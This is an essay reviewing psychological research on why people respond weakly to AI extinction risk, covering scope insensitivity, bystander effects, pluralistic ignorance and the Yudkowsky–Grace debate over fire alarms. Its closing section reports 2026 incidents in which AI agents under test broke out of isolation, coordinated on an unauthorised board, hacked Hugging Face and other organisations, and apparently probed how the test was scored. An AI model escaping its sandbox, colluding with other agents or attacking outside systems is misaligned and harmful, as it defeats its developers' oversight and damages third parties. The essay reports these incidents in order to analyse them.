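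People don't seem to multiply a disaster's probability by its size even after they are taught to. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) gave about half of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in this method. One exercise concerned a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but could kill thousands, and so was worth preparing for. The trainees mostly learned the method, with 85% getting at least two of three practice questions right. All the participants then rated where society should put limited resources, on a scale from −3 (current needs such as healthcare) to +3 (preventing extinction). The average was −0.69 with training and −0.68 without, so both groups slightly favoured current needs. The training did lower people's estimates of the chance of extinction this century, from a median of 12% to 5%.

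In an earlier survey, Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans how likely extinction was within a century and how likely it would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%, or 400 million and 2.4 billion expected deaths. Among 143 people surveyed in China, the medians were 15% and 40%. The researchers then surveyed another 1,000 Americans and tried to make the stakes more obvious to half of them by first asking the same question about a risk to a city of one million. This lowered the probability that people required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change their priorities.

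These surveys asked about extinction from any cause, with AI as one example beside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. They are closer to the subject than most of the evidence in this area, and they suggest that people don't set their priorities by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because, as Coleman and colleagues point out, some people may think it matters more to relieve suffering now than to protect humanity's future.

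### Concern and the number of lives

Psychologists use the term scope insensitivity for the weak link between people's concern about a harm and the number of victims. In the best-known demonstration, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Shoppers told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at risk offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average offer by a tenth.

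Exxon funded this research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected to face surveys of this kind in court. Economists who defended the surveys disputed the result. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys* (1997), Richard Carson counted more than 30 tests that compared separate groups of people, and in most of them people offered to pay more for a larger benefit. So people often respond to the size of a problem, but that doesn't mean they care a hundred times as much about one a hundred times larger.

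The psychologist Paul Slovic has spent much of his career studying the same problem with human lives. He and his colleagues asked people how large various wars seemed, and found that perceived size grew roughly as the death toll raised to the power of 0.32. A war with ten times as many deaths therefore seems about twice as large, and one that killed eight billion people would seem only about nine times as large as one that killed eight million. Slovic and his co-authors quote the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said of nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

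In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugee camps, where it would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. Some camps held 11,000 refugees and others 250,000. The researchers left out the students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in the small camps. The rest rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and said they would send the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. The researchers called this effect psychophysical numbing, adapting a term Lifton had used for the survivors of Hiroshima. Saving 1,500 people feels like less in a large camp because they are a smaller share of the people there.

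The finding has held up only in part. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. The plane experiment replicated twice. In the other, students comparing refugee aid with spending on roads or jobs had originally been keener to save 4,500 people from a small camp than 4,500 from a large one, but three replications found the opposite preference. The numbing also depends on how deaths are presented. When Slovic's colleagues described wars in deaths per day instead of total deaths, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99, and the numbing practically vanished.

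It is also unclear how the camp results apply to extinction. Students preferred to help the small camp because the plane met a large share of its need. Preventing extinction saves everyone at risk, so by the same reasoning it should be very attractive. Numbing probably applies better to small changes in probability. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million expected lives, but people may think one percentage point is hardly worth the trouble.

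The refugees were also strangers, whereas an extinction would include the person answering the question. *The Risks We Dread* (2012), a study of fear rather than charity, is more relevant here. When a risk threatened people's own community, their fear rose as the number of possible deaths went from 10 to 100, then stayed about the same at 1,000. If fear has stopped rising by then, people would fear the end of humanity about as much as a bad accident.

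Research on charity is less consistent. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people help less as the group of victims grows, an effect known as compassion fade. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, suggest that the decline may begin with the second victim, but they reversed it by describing several victims as a single unit, as the word "humanity" already does. *Compassion for all*, an analysis of real online donations, found that projects raised more money when donors perceived more victims. The effect therefore seems to occur in some settings and to be absent or reversed in others. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, about genocide, Slovic argues for laws and institutions that would lead to action even when statistics fail to move anyone.

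### Feeling, distance and routine

Numbers are only one reason a danger might fail to frighten people. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, asks readers to imagine a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing all human life within 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off on using it, although they hear a similar figure for AI without much alarm. He explains this by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it calls up. The word "nuclear" brings to mind bombs and meltdowns, whereas AI mostly brings to mind a helpful program.

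Wiggins offers no experiment, but psychologists have tested the idea on nuclear power itself. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave people short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described either the benefits or the risks as high or low. People who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks lower, although they had read nothing about the risks, and people who read that the risks were high tended to judge the benefits lower. In two larger studies published in 2022, Emir Efendić and colleagues found the same overall pattern, except that people who read that the benefits were low didn't judge the risks higher.

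If this carries over to AI, a useful chatbot should make extinction seem less likely. YouGov's October 2025 survey doesn't fit that prediction well, since most chatbot users found the tools helpful, yet most respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Many people evidently like chatbots and still expect AI to lead somewhere bad.

Psychological distance is the sense that something is far from oneself. It can be far off in time or space, happen to other people, or seem unlikely. In 2013, Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues tested the effect of distance in time with a game in which groups of six players could keep their money or pay some of it into a common fund against climate change. If the fund fell short of a target, the players would probably lose a further payment. Seven of ten groups reached the target when that payment would come the next day, and four of eleven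 when it would come seven weeks later. No group reached it when the money would instead go to planting trees, which would benefit people decades later.

Extinction from AI feels remote mainly because it is hypothetical and has no precedent, rather than because it is far off in time. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and nearly half of Americans expect superhuman AI within five. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, suggests that AI scientists can easily imagine losing money or a job if they stop, but can hardly imagine how an AI would wipe out humanity. That is plausible, although nobody appears to have tested it on AI scientists. Research on climate change suggests that making a danger seem closer may not prompt action. A 2023 review by Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues concluded that most people already see climate change as close, and that experiments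 which make it feel closer don't reliably lead people to do more.

Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that things will go on as usual, even when a disaster has begun. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone, give the Titanic and Chernobyl as examples. They write that when authorities insist a disaster cannot happen, people struggle to believe in it even when "the ship beneath their feet is taking on water."

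Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime measured something similar around 1990, when they ran five evacuations of an underground station in Newcastle, England, each with a different warning. When they only rang the alarm bell, passengers mostly carried on as before, and the station still wasn't clear when the researchers ended the exercise after almost 15 minutes. When staff watched on cameras and announced what was wrong and where people should go, the station emptied in under six minutes. Some of the inertia was reasonable, since most alarm bells in public buildings are false alarms or drills. The contrast still suggests that a general alarm does little and that specific instructions do much more. Warnings about AI are usually like the bell, and it isn't obvious what the specific instructions would be.

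### Critch's list of biases

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, worried more about the people who build AI than about the public. In 2018 he drafted a passage for a research agenda, describing biases that could lead developers to misjudge a system so powerful that nobody could stop it. A prospective co-author asked him to remove it, saying that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science, and later dropped out of the project. Critch published the passage years afterwards. He had chosen biases that he thought had survived psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers failed to reproduce many well-known findings.

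One of them, scope insensitivity, has the mixed record described above. Critch himself cites Carson's paper, which argues against the claim. The other four have different records.

The illusion of control is an exaggerated belief in one's power over an outcome. In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, against $1.96 for people who had been given one. Critch cited a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 experiments on the bias. In 2021, Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons published 17 experiments with 10,825 people, and found that letting people choose rarely made them think they were more likely to win. The broader bias may exist, but Langer's experiment, its most famous demonstration, now looks doubtful.

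The evidence is stronger for escalation of commitment, which means continuing with a failing plan because one has already invested in it. Critch noted that software teams seem especially prone to it. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated classic experiments across 36 samples with more than 6,000 people in total, tested the related sunk cost effect. Participants imagined holding a ticket to a football game on a freezing day, and were somewhat more inclined to go if they had paid for it than if it had been free. The effect was small, but it may be larger for AI companies, which have invested billions of dollars.

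The mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things they encounter repeatedly, also has strong support. Critch relied on a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments. A 2017 meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with repeated exposure and then declines. These experiments mostly used things such as shapes, words and faces, so extending the results to trust in a machine that someone has worked on for a year is speculative.

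Optimism bias is the belief that one is less likely than one's peers to get cancer, divorce or have a car accident. People keep reporting this belief in new studies, but researchers dispute what their answers mean. In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed that the usual way of measuring the bias can make realistic people look too optimistic. The bias also applies poorly to extinction, because nobody can hope to be luckier than their neighbours if everyone dies. It does apply to a developer who believes that their company's systems are safer than a rival's, which was one of the two ways Critch thought it might operate.

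### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

Some philosophers who work on extinction think it would be far worse than any catastrophe that leaves survivors, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, and expected most people to disagree.

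Derek Parfit claimed that most people see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that he was right about most people. They asked participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone, using 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked these in the expected order then said which difference was greater. Those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% were counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the task, and the answers varied considerably between versions.

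| Version of the task | UK, uniquely bad | US, uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and the text asks participants to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants eventually live in a much better world | 77% | 67% |

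The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855. All the increases over the first row were statistically significant except the American one for sterilisation. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims' deaths and suffering, and neglect the future unless someone draws their attention to it. Another sample consisted of 71 people whose main cause was reducing the risk of extinction or similar catastrophes. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. They may have taken up the cause because they already held this view, or they may have learned it from others in the cause.

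The researchers suggest that this could partly explain why society spends so little on preventing extinction. It could affect how people rank extinction against other catastrophes, but it is a weak explanation for the muted response to AI. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has reason to worry about the deaths of eight billion people, and killing 80% of them would be an unprecedented horror. The answers in the first row may not be an error, since a person who counts deaths will choose the first difference, which accounts for 80% of them.

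People didn't regard extinction as unimportant, either. In another study by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans leaned towards funding its prevention over areas such as education and healthcare, averaging 5.43 on a scale where 4 was neutral. But when Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, ahead of only transport and car crashes. As in the opinion polls, support for preventing extinction was strongest when people didn't have to compare it with a list of familiar alternatives.

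### Whether worry runs out

A person's worries might also compete with one another, so that when one fear grows, others shrink. Researchers on climate change call this the finite pool of worry. Critics of extinction warnings have used a version of this idea to argue against those warnings. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts how the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

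Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines somewhat increased belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which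 had 4,800 participants.

This is some of the best direct evidence on warnings about AI, but people read only a few headlines and answered at once. Fear of AI could still crowd out other subjects in places the experiments did not cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point about regulators' agendas and research funding. The experiments also tested only whether warnings about AI crowd out other concerns. To explain the muted response, everyday worries would have to crowd out extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't try to make people worry more about rent or illness.

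The evidence on whether one worry displaces another comes from research on climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The pandemic had barely reduced their concern about the climate, which they still called the bigger threat. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025) lists studies with contrary results, including some in which worry fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts, and describes the evidence as mixed. Attention may be more limited than worry. Matthew Sisco, Elke Weber and colleagues studied both during the pandemic and found that attention to the climate fell, while people who worried more about the virus tended to worry more about the climate too. A limit on attention would fit the American polls, in which people say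 that AI frightens them and then vote on the economy.

### How much weak feeling can explain

Of this evidence, only Hoes and Gilardi's experiments concern AI directly. In them, warnings had a modest effect, whereas the theory of numbness would predict almost none. Coleman's and Schubert's studies are about extinction but not AI in particular. The other studies concern birds, refugees, climate funds, lottery tickets and an underground station.

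The same biases can also make people too afraid. In a study that Slovic summarised in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts in risk ranked it twentieth. Slovic found that people fear a hazard most when it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, new and poorly understood. Extinction from AI fits that description closely, so his research on dread implies that people will fear it strongly, while his research on numbing implies that they will feel little fear. If both effects are real, the theory has to explain which prevails for AI and why, or it will fit any reaction. Critch recognised that people might overestimate technological risks, but did not think this was what was holding AI back.

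Numbness to large numbers also doesn't explain why people react differently to dangers of similar size. A nuclear world war could kill hundreds of millions, yet Americans ranked another world war second among their fears in Chapman University's survey, more than 80 years after the last one ended. Wiggins would answer that people have seen pictures of war, and that only an AI disaster that affected daily life would change how AI feels. On that view, fear depends mostly on vividness and only a little on the number of deaths.

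Weak feeling, as an explanation for inaction, best fits people who told Quinnipiac they were only somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival. It is much less convincing for the slightly larger group who said they were very concerned. If they meant it, they already have the feeling that Slovic thinks statistics fail to produce, but few of them have acted on it either.

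## Staying calm because others look calm

People who are frightened of AI may still do nothing because nobody around them looks frightened. The best-known evidence for this kind of influence comes from an experiment with a smoky room. Eliezer Yudkowsky brought it into the debate over extinction risk in 2017, to explain why he expected that no event would ever make fear of advanced AI respectable.

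### The smoke experiment

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at a city university. While each student filled in a questionnaire in a small waiting room, whitish smoke began to come through a vent in the wall, and it kept coming. They watched through one-way glass to see whether anybody would leave to report it, and stopped the experiment after six minutes, when the smoke was thick enough to make it hard to see.

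Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Another ten each waited with two actors, who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. Only one of these ten reported it, while the rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three ordinary students. If group members had behaved like students alone, the chance that none of the three would report the smoke was 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2%, so somebody should have reported it in nearly every group. Somebody did in only three of the eight. Of the 24 students in these groups, only one reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became unpleasant.

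Those who stayed put said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought it was smog, pumped in to imitate a city, and two students from different groups suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of them said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. The results suggest otherwise, so people who say their calm about AI has nothing to do with anyone else could also be mistaken.

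One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly think most others do not. In a group of three uneasy students, for example, each tries to look composed while checking how the others are taking it, so each sees two calm faces and concludes that he alone is worried.

Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different account, in which the calm faces changed what the students thought the smoke was. The difference matters for AI. If other people's calm persuades us that there is no danger, most people in a calm society should be unworried. If it only makes us ashamed to show our worry, many people should be worried but do little, which is closer to what the polls show.

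A crowd can also hold people back when they can't see each other's faces. In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, described in a Macmillan psychology textbook, students in separate rooms heard another student apparently have a seizure over an intercom. Everyone who thought they were the only listener went to help, 85% of them before the seizure ended. Of those who thought four others were listening, only 31% helped in that time. The usual explanation is that each person felt less responsible because somebody else might act. This could apply to extinction from AI at least as well as embarrassment does, since the danger threatens eight billion people and dealing with it seems to be the job of a small number of experts.

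The smoke experiment was small, but later research broadly supports it. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that people help less when others are present, although the effect was weaker in clearly dangerous emergencies. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular beliefs, quotes a study of video footage from several countries in which bystanders usually intervened in public conflicts, and somebody was more likely to help when more people were there. A street fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent could be steam. The danger from AI is more like the smoke, since most people have never seen a clear example of it. The AI case differs in that many experts have told the public that AI might kill them, while nobody had told the students that the building might be on fire.

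### Yudkowsky's argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky asked why people leave a building when a fire alarm rings but hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door, even though smoke is better evidence of a fire. He wrote that he couldn't remember any alarm in his life that had signaled a real fire.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm creates common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. A student who sees smoke doesn't know what the others make of it, or what they would think of him if he ran. When a bell rings, everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He concludes that people who hesitate believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really unsure how others will judge them.

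Yudkowsky applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. In 2017, many researchers said AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on its dangers, which implied that they would start when some sign showed it was close. He argued that they would never get a sign that everyone accepted.

His historical reason is that even the people who make a breakthrough often fail to see it coming, and everyone else knows still less. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. A technology arrives when the most knowledgeable team can build it, but most people estimate the date from how hard the problem looks to them.

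Yudkowsky also thought that people could always argue about what an achievement meant. Some had expected that a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the easier conclusion was that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed. Leading researchers had written that they would take AGI seriously when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine's intelligence impressed them. Yudkowsky replied that all of these signs would come too late.

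Eliezer Yudkowsky suspected that many confident statements about distant AGI had little thought behind them. At a conference, he asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively, and one suggestion was putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance within 44 years. Others, asked when every occupation could be fully automated, gave a 50% chance within 121 years.

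Yudkowsky offers a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years imagines that everyone else on Earth agrees with that estimate and on the right response. If acting then feels easy, their hesitation wasn't about how soon AGI would arrive.

He also thought that putting things off was habit-forming. In the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded to work on AI safety, people who planned to donate "next year" often still planned to donate "next year" when the time came. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) introduced the essay to supporters by quoting its ending, a warning that those who wait may act "too late to help much, in the best case." MIRI depended on donations, so it had its own reason to discourage waiting, though this doesn't affect the argument.

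### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the survey, works at AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop. Grace (2021) agreed that shame about looking frightened probably makes people less cautious, but doubted that fire alarms fix the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stay where they are even though an alarm is also ringing. In another filmed test, people hear an alarm and wait for somebody to tell them what to do, then respond readily when a person in a vest tells them to leave.

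She also collected about a month of Twitter posts about people ignoring alarms, some of which may have been drills, in places such as an airport, a hospital and a subway station. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store in Britain killed ten people, all in its restaurant, where some customers had reportedly hoped to finish their meals. Most passengers in the Newcastle underground station carried on when only the bell rang, which also fits her argument.

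Grace thinks fire alarms get people out for several reasons. They wake people who are asleep, and the noise is unbearable. In schools and dormitories, an authority has already decided that everyone must leave, so people who leave look obedient rather than afraid. An alarm also gives a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement. Evidence about AI can do this even when it doesn't convince everyone. Someone embarrassed to say that AI scares them can mention that the median researcher in a survey gave a 5% chance to an outcome about as bad as the destruction of the world.

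Grace thinks concern usually rises in steps. In a possible fire, for example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person wonders if it is smoke, and somebody goes to look. Each remark makes the next one less embarrassing. Once one person has left the building, it is easier for others to follow, and the people outside may begin to feel like a group and look down on those who stayed. She thinks concern about climate change, the ozone layer and genetic engineering grew this way, with no single moment that convinced everyone.

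Yudkowsky and Grace both think embarrassment suppresses caution, and neither is counting on an alarm. They disagree over whether anything less than an alarm can help. Yudkowsky expects people to feel about as uncertain and embarrassed as they do now until AGI is very close, because disputed evidence can't change those feelings. He concludes that a person must either act in spite of them or act too late. Grace expects evidence and conversation to gradually reduce the embarrassment, so she thinks a person can follow the discussion, allow for its bias towards calm and decide when to act.

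Grace's examples show that people have become worried about many dangers without an alarm, but not that they acted in time. One example is Covid-19, and few would call the early response to it a success. Gradual concern also needs enough time to build, and Grace admits that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge."

She also raises doubts about Yudkowsky's use of the smoke experiment. The smoke was harmless, so the students who stayed were right. Three people's impressions are more evidence than one person's, and a student alone may have been too quick to worry. Embarrassment may also have little to do with showing fear in particular. Grace finds it just as hard to wear a cape in public or be the first to dance. If people mainly dislike standing out, their reluctance to talk about extinction would fade once enough others were talking about it, and dismissing the danger would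 become awkward.

### Guessing what other people think

Both accounts depend on people being wrong, or at least unsure, about what others think. Researchers can measure this by asking people for their own opinion and for a guess at everyone else's. Some of the most careful studies concern climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what share of the country was worried about the climate and what share supported each of four climate policies, then compared the guesses with national polls from the same year.

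| Opinion | Americans who held it | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43.3% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, returned through tax breaks | 67% | 36.6% |
| Support building renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43.4% |
| Support a requirement for 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 39.5% |
| Support the Green New Deal | 66% | 37.9% |

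Supporters of these policies outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but the average American thought it was nearly the reverse. Depending on the question, 79% to 88% of people underestimated support. Democrats, Republicans and independents all did so, in every state. Many guesses clustered around 50% and 25%, so some respondents may have picked a round number because they had never thought about the question. People also tend to underestimate large percentages, but that would pull their guesses towards the middle and wouldn't explain an average below half.

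Sparkman and colleagues also cite research showing that people's sense of public opinion can lag years behind actual opinion, especially when opinion has changed recently and the law hasn't. Both conditions largely apply to AI in the United States.

If people do nothing because they think they are alone, telling them how many others share their view should help. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, tested this with 3,653 adults in 11 countries, including China, Germany and India. In every country, participants underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who accept that humans contribute to climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then gave some participants the true figure for their country.

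Learning the real figure did very little. Geiger and colleagues had hoped it would make people more willing to change how they live and more likely to want their government to give the climate a higher priority. The only effect they picked out was a slight increase in willingness to express one's opinion, estimated at 0.05 with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.11, so there may have been no effect at all. Some earlier experiments had found larger effects, but the researchers note that many of these gave people invented figures, which may have exaggerated the agreement. Their own study measured only what people said they would do, but people who don't say they will act are unlikely to act.

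An equivalent study for AI would ask people how many others they think fear extinction. The American polls of autumn 2026 covered only respondents' own views, so they cannot show whether people underestimate each other's concern. The error might be smaller than for climate change, because news outlets reported the polls widely and most people had followed the story, or larger, because most worried people have done nothing that others could see. Even if it is large, the results from the 11 countries suggest that correcting it would not lead many people to protest.

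### Why one silent person can matter

People who think they are in a minority may keep quiet or say the opposite of what they believe. The economist Timur Kuran called the latter preference falsification. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. Citizens who privately disliked their government helped it look popular by applauding in public, and each person's applause made it harder for others to stop.

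Kuran's theory uses an idea from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who proposed in 1978 that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Suppose ten employees of an AI company all privately believe that their work could kill everyone. One will say so publicly whatever the others do, so her threshold is 0. Another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who will speak only after the other nine have. When the first employee speaks, the one with a threshold of 1 follows, then the one with a threshold of 2, until all ten have spoken.

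Suppose the employee who needed to hear one colleague now needs to hear two, and nothing else changes. The first employee still speaks, but nobody has a threshold of 1 any more, so the other nine stay silent. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. In an anonymous survey, every employee in both groups would say they were afraid. But all ten would speak out in the first group, while only one would in the second, and outsiders could dismiss that person as a crank.

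A change elsewhere in the line would silence fewer people. If the employee who needed to hear five colleagues now needs six, five people speak before the process stops. So the number of people who speak out is a poor guide to the number who are worried. This also makes hidden fear hard to test as an explanation, because it can account for both a silent workplace and a sudden uproar. Only evidence of what people thought before they spoke, such as an anonymous survey, can show that the fear was there.

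Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, express the pressures on one person as a formula. The person can speak for a new view (*x* = 1), speak for the old one (*x* = −1) or say nothing (*x* = 0). The value of each choice to them is

*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*

*b* is any practical benefit of backing the new view, and *c* is the downside of speaking on either side. The person's own attitude is *y*, from −1 (fully for the old view) to 1 (fully for the new one), and *ỹ* is their estimate of the average attitude. The weights *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how much they care about being true to themselves and about fitting in. Saying nothing has a value of 0, so they speak only if the value of speaking is above 0.

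For example, suppose *b* is 0, *c* is 0.5 and both weights are 1. If a woman favours slowing AI down (*y* = 0.6) but thinks that most people are mildly against it (*ỹ* = −0.4), speaking her mind is worth −0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.3 to her, so she stays quiet. If she thinks they are mildly in favour (*ỹ* = 0.4), it is worth 0.5, and she speaks. If a man leans only slightly towards slowing down (*y* = 0.2) and thinks that others are strongly against it (*ỹ* = −0.8), arguing against a slowdown is worth −0.5 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.1 to him, so he publicly opposes something he privately wants.

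In the model, people learn about each other by watching those who speak. If 10 people in 100 speak for a slowdown, 20 speak against it and 70 say nothing, opinion appears to be two to one against, whatever the 70 think. Gavrilets and colleagues also found that pluralistic ignorance can arise even when everyone speaks honestly, because people change their own minds faster than they change their beliefs about others. The model's account of how cultures differ rests on simplified assumptions that still need testing against data. The model shows how such misperceptions could arise and last, but it isn't evidence that they are common about AI.

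Preference falsification probably describes AI researchers better than the public, because researchers have more to lose by speaking. The researchers who gave a 5% chance of catastrophe in a survey worked in a field where, by Yudkowsky's account, most of the famous researchers on a panel would agree on stage that AGI was very far off. A person can hold both views, and someone who gives a 5% estimate isn't necessarily afraid. Still, researchers put a number on a danger in the survey that few of them raised in public.

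Andrew Critch's dispute with his prospective co-author may be an example of the fear of seeming odd. The co-author objected to the list of biases based on a guess about how other AI researchers would react. If most of them would have read the list with interest, a mistaken guess kept it unpublished for years. This is only one disagreement, though, known only from Critch's side, and the co-author may simply have thought the passage made the paper worse.

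Ordinary citizens have less reason to hide their opinions from pollsters, and most say they are worried. If they hide that worry from anyone, it is probably friends and colleagues, to whom they may seldom mention the subject.

### The warnings of 2026

The web page *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes fire alarms from warning shots. A fire alarm would be an achievement that everyone had agreed to treat as a sign that AGI was near. The page lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as past candidates, which AI has since mastered without any such agreement. A typical warning shot would be an AI trying to break out of a lab.

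Something close to that happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills in what was supposed to be isolation when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

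People who fear extinction can point to hundreds of AI systems working together outside the limits their makers had set. But METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, and a sceptic can put the incident down to a badly secured test. Yudkowsky had predicted that warning signs would be open to dispute in this way.

The break-in did lead OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But Amodei did not call for the leading companies to slow down together until 12 September, two months after the break-in and four days after Coxon resigned.

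The timing suggests that one insider's resignation did more than the incident to make concern respectable, as one would expect from Grace's reply. She argued that a famous scientist calling AI a problem is more like a fire alarm than any technical milestone is, because someone else has taken responsibility for judging the danger. One colleague's example also seems to have been enough to meet Hubinger's threshold for backing Coxon publicly. But Amodei may have been planning his essay for some time, and he had other reasons to write it. At the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

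One of Yudkowsky's predictions now looks wrong. He expected that, even when AGI was almost ready, heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles about how foolish it was to worry that it might destroy all life. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*, 2026). People in their position can evidently express this fear without losing their standing.

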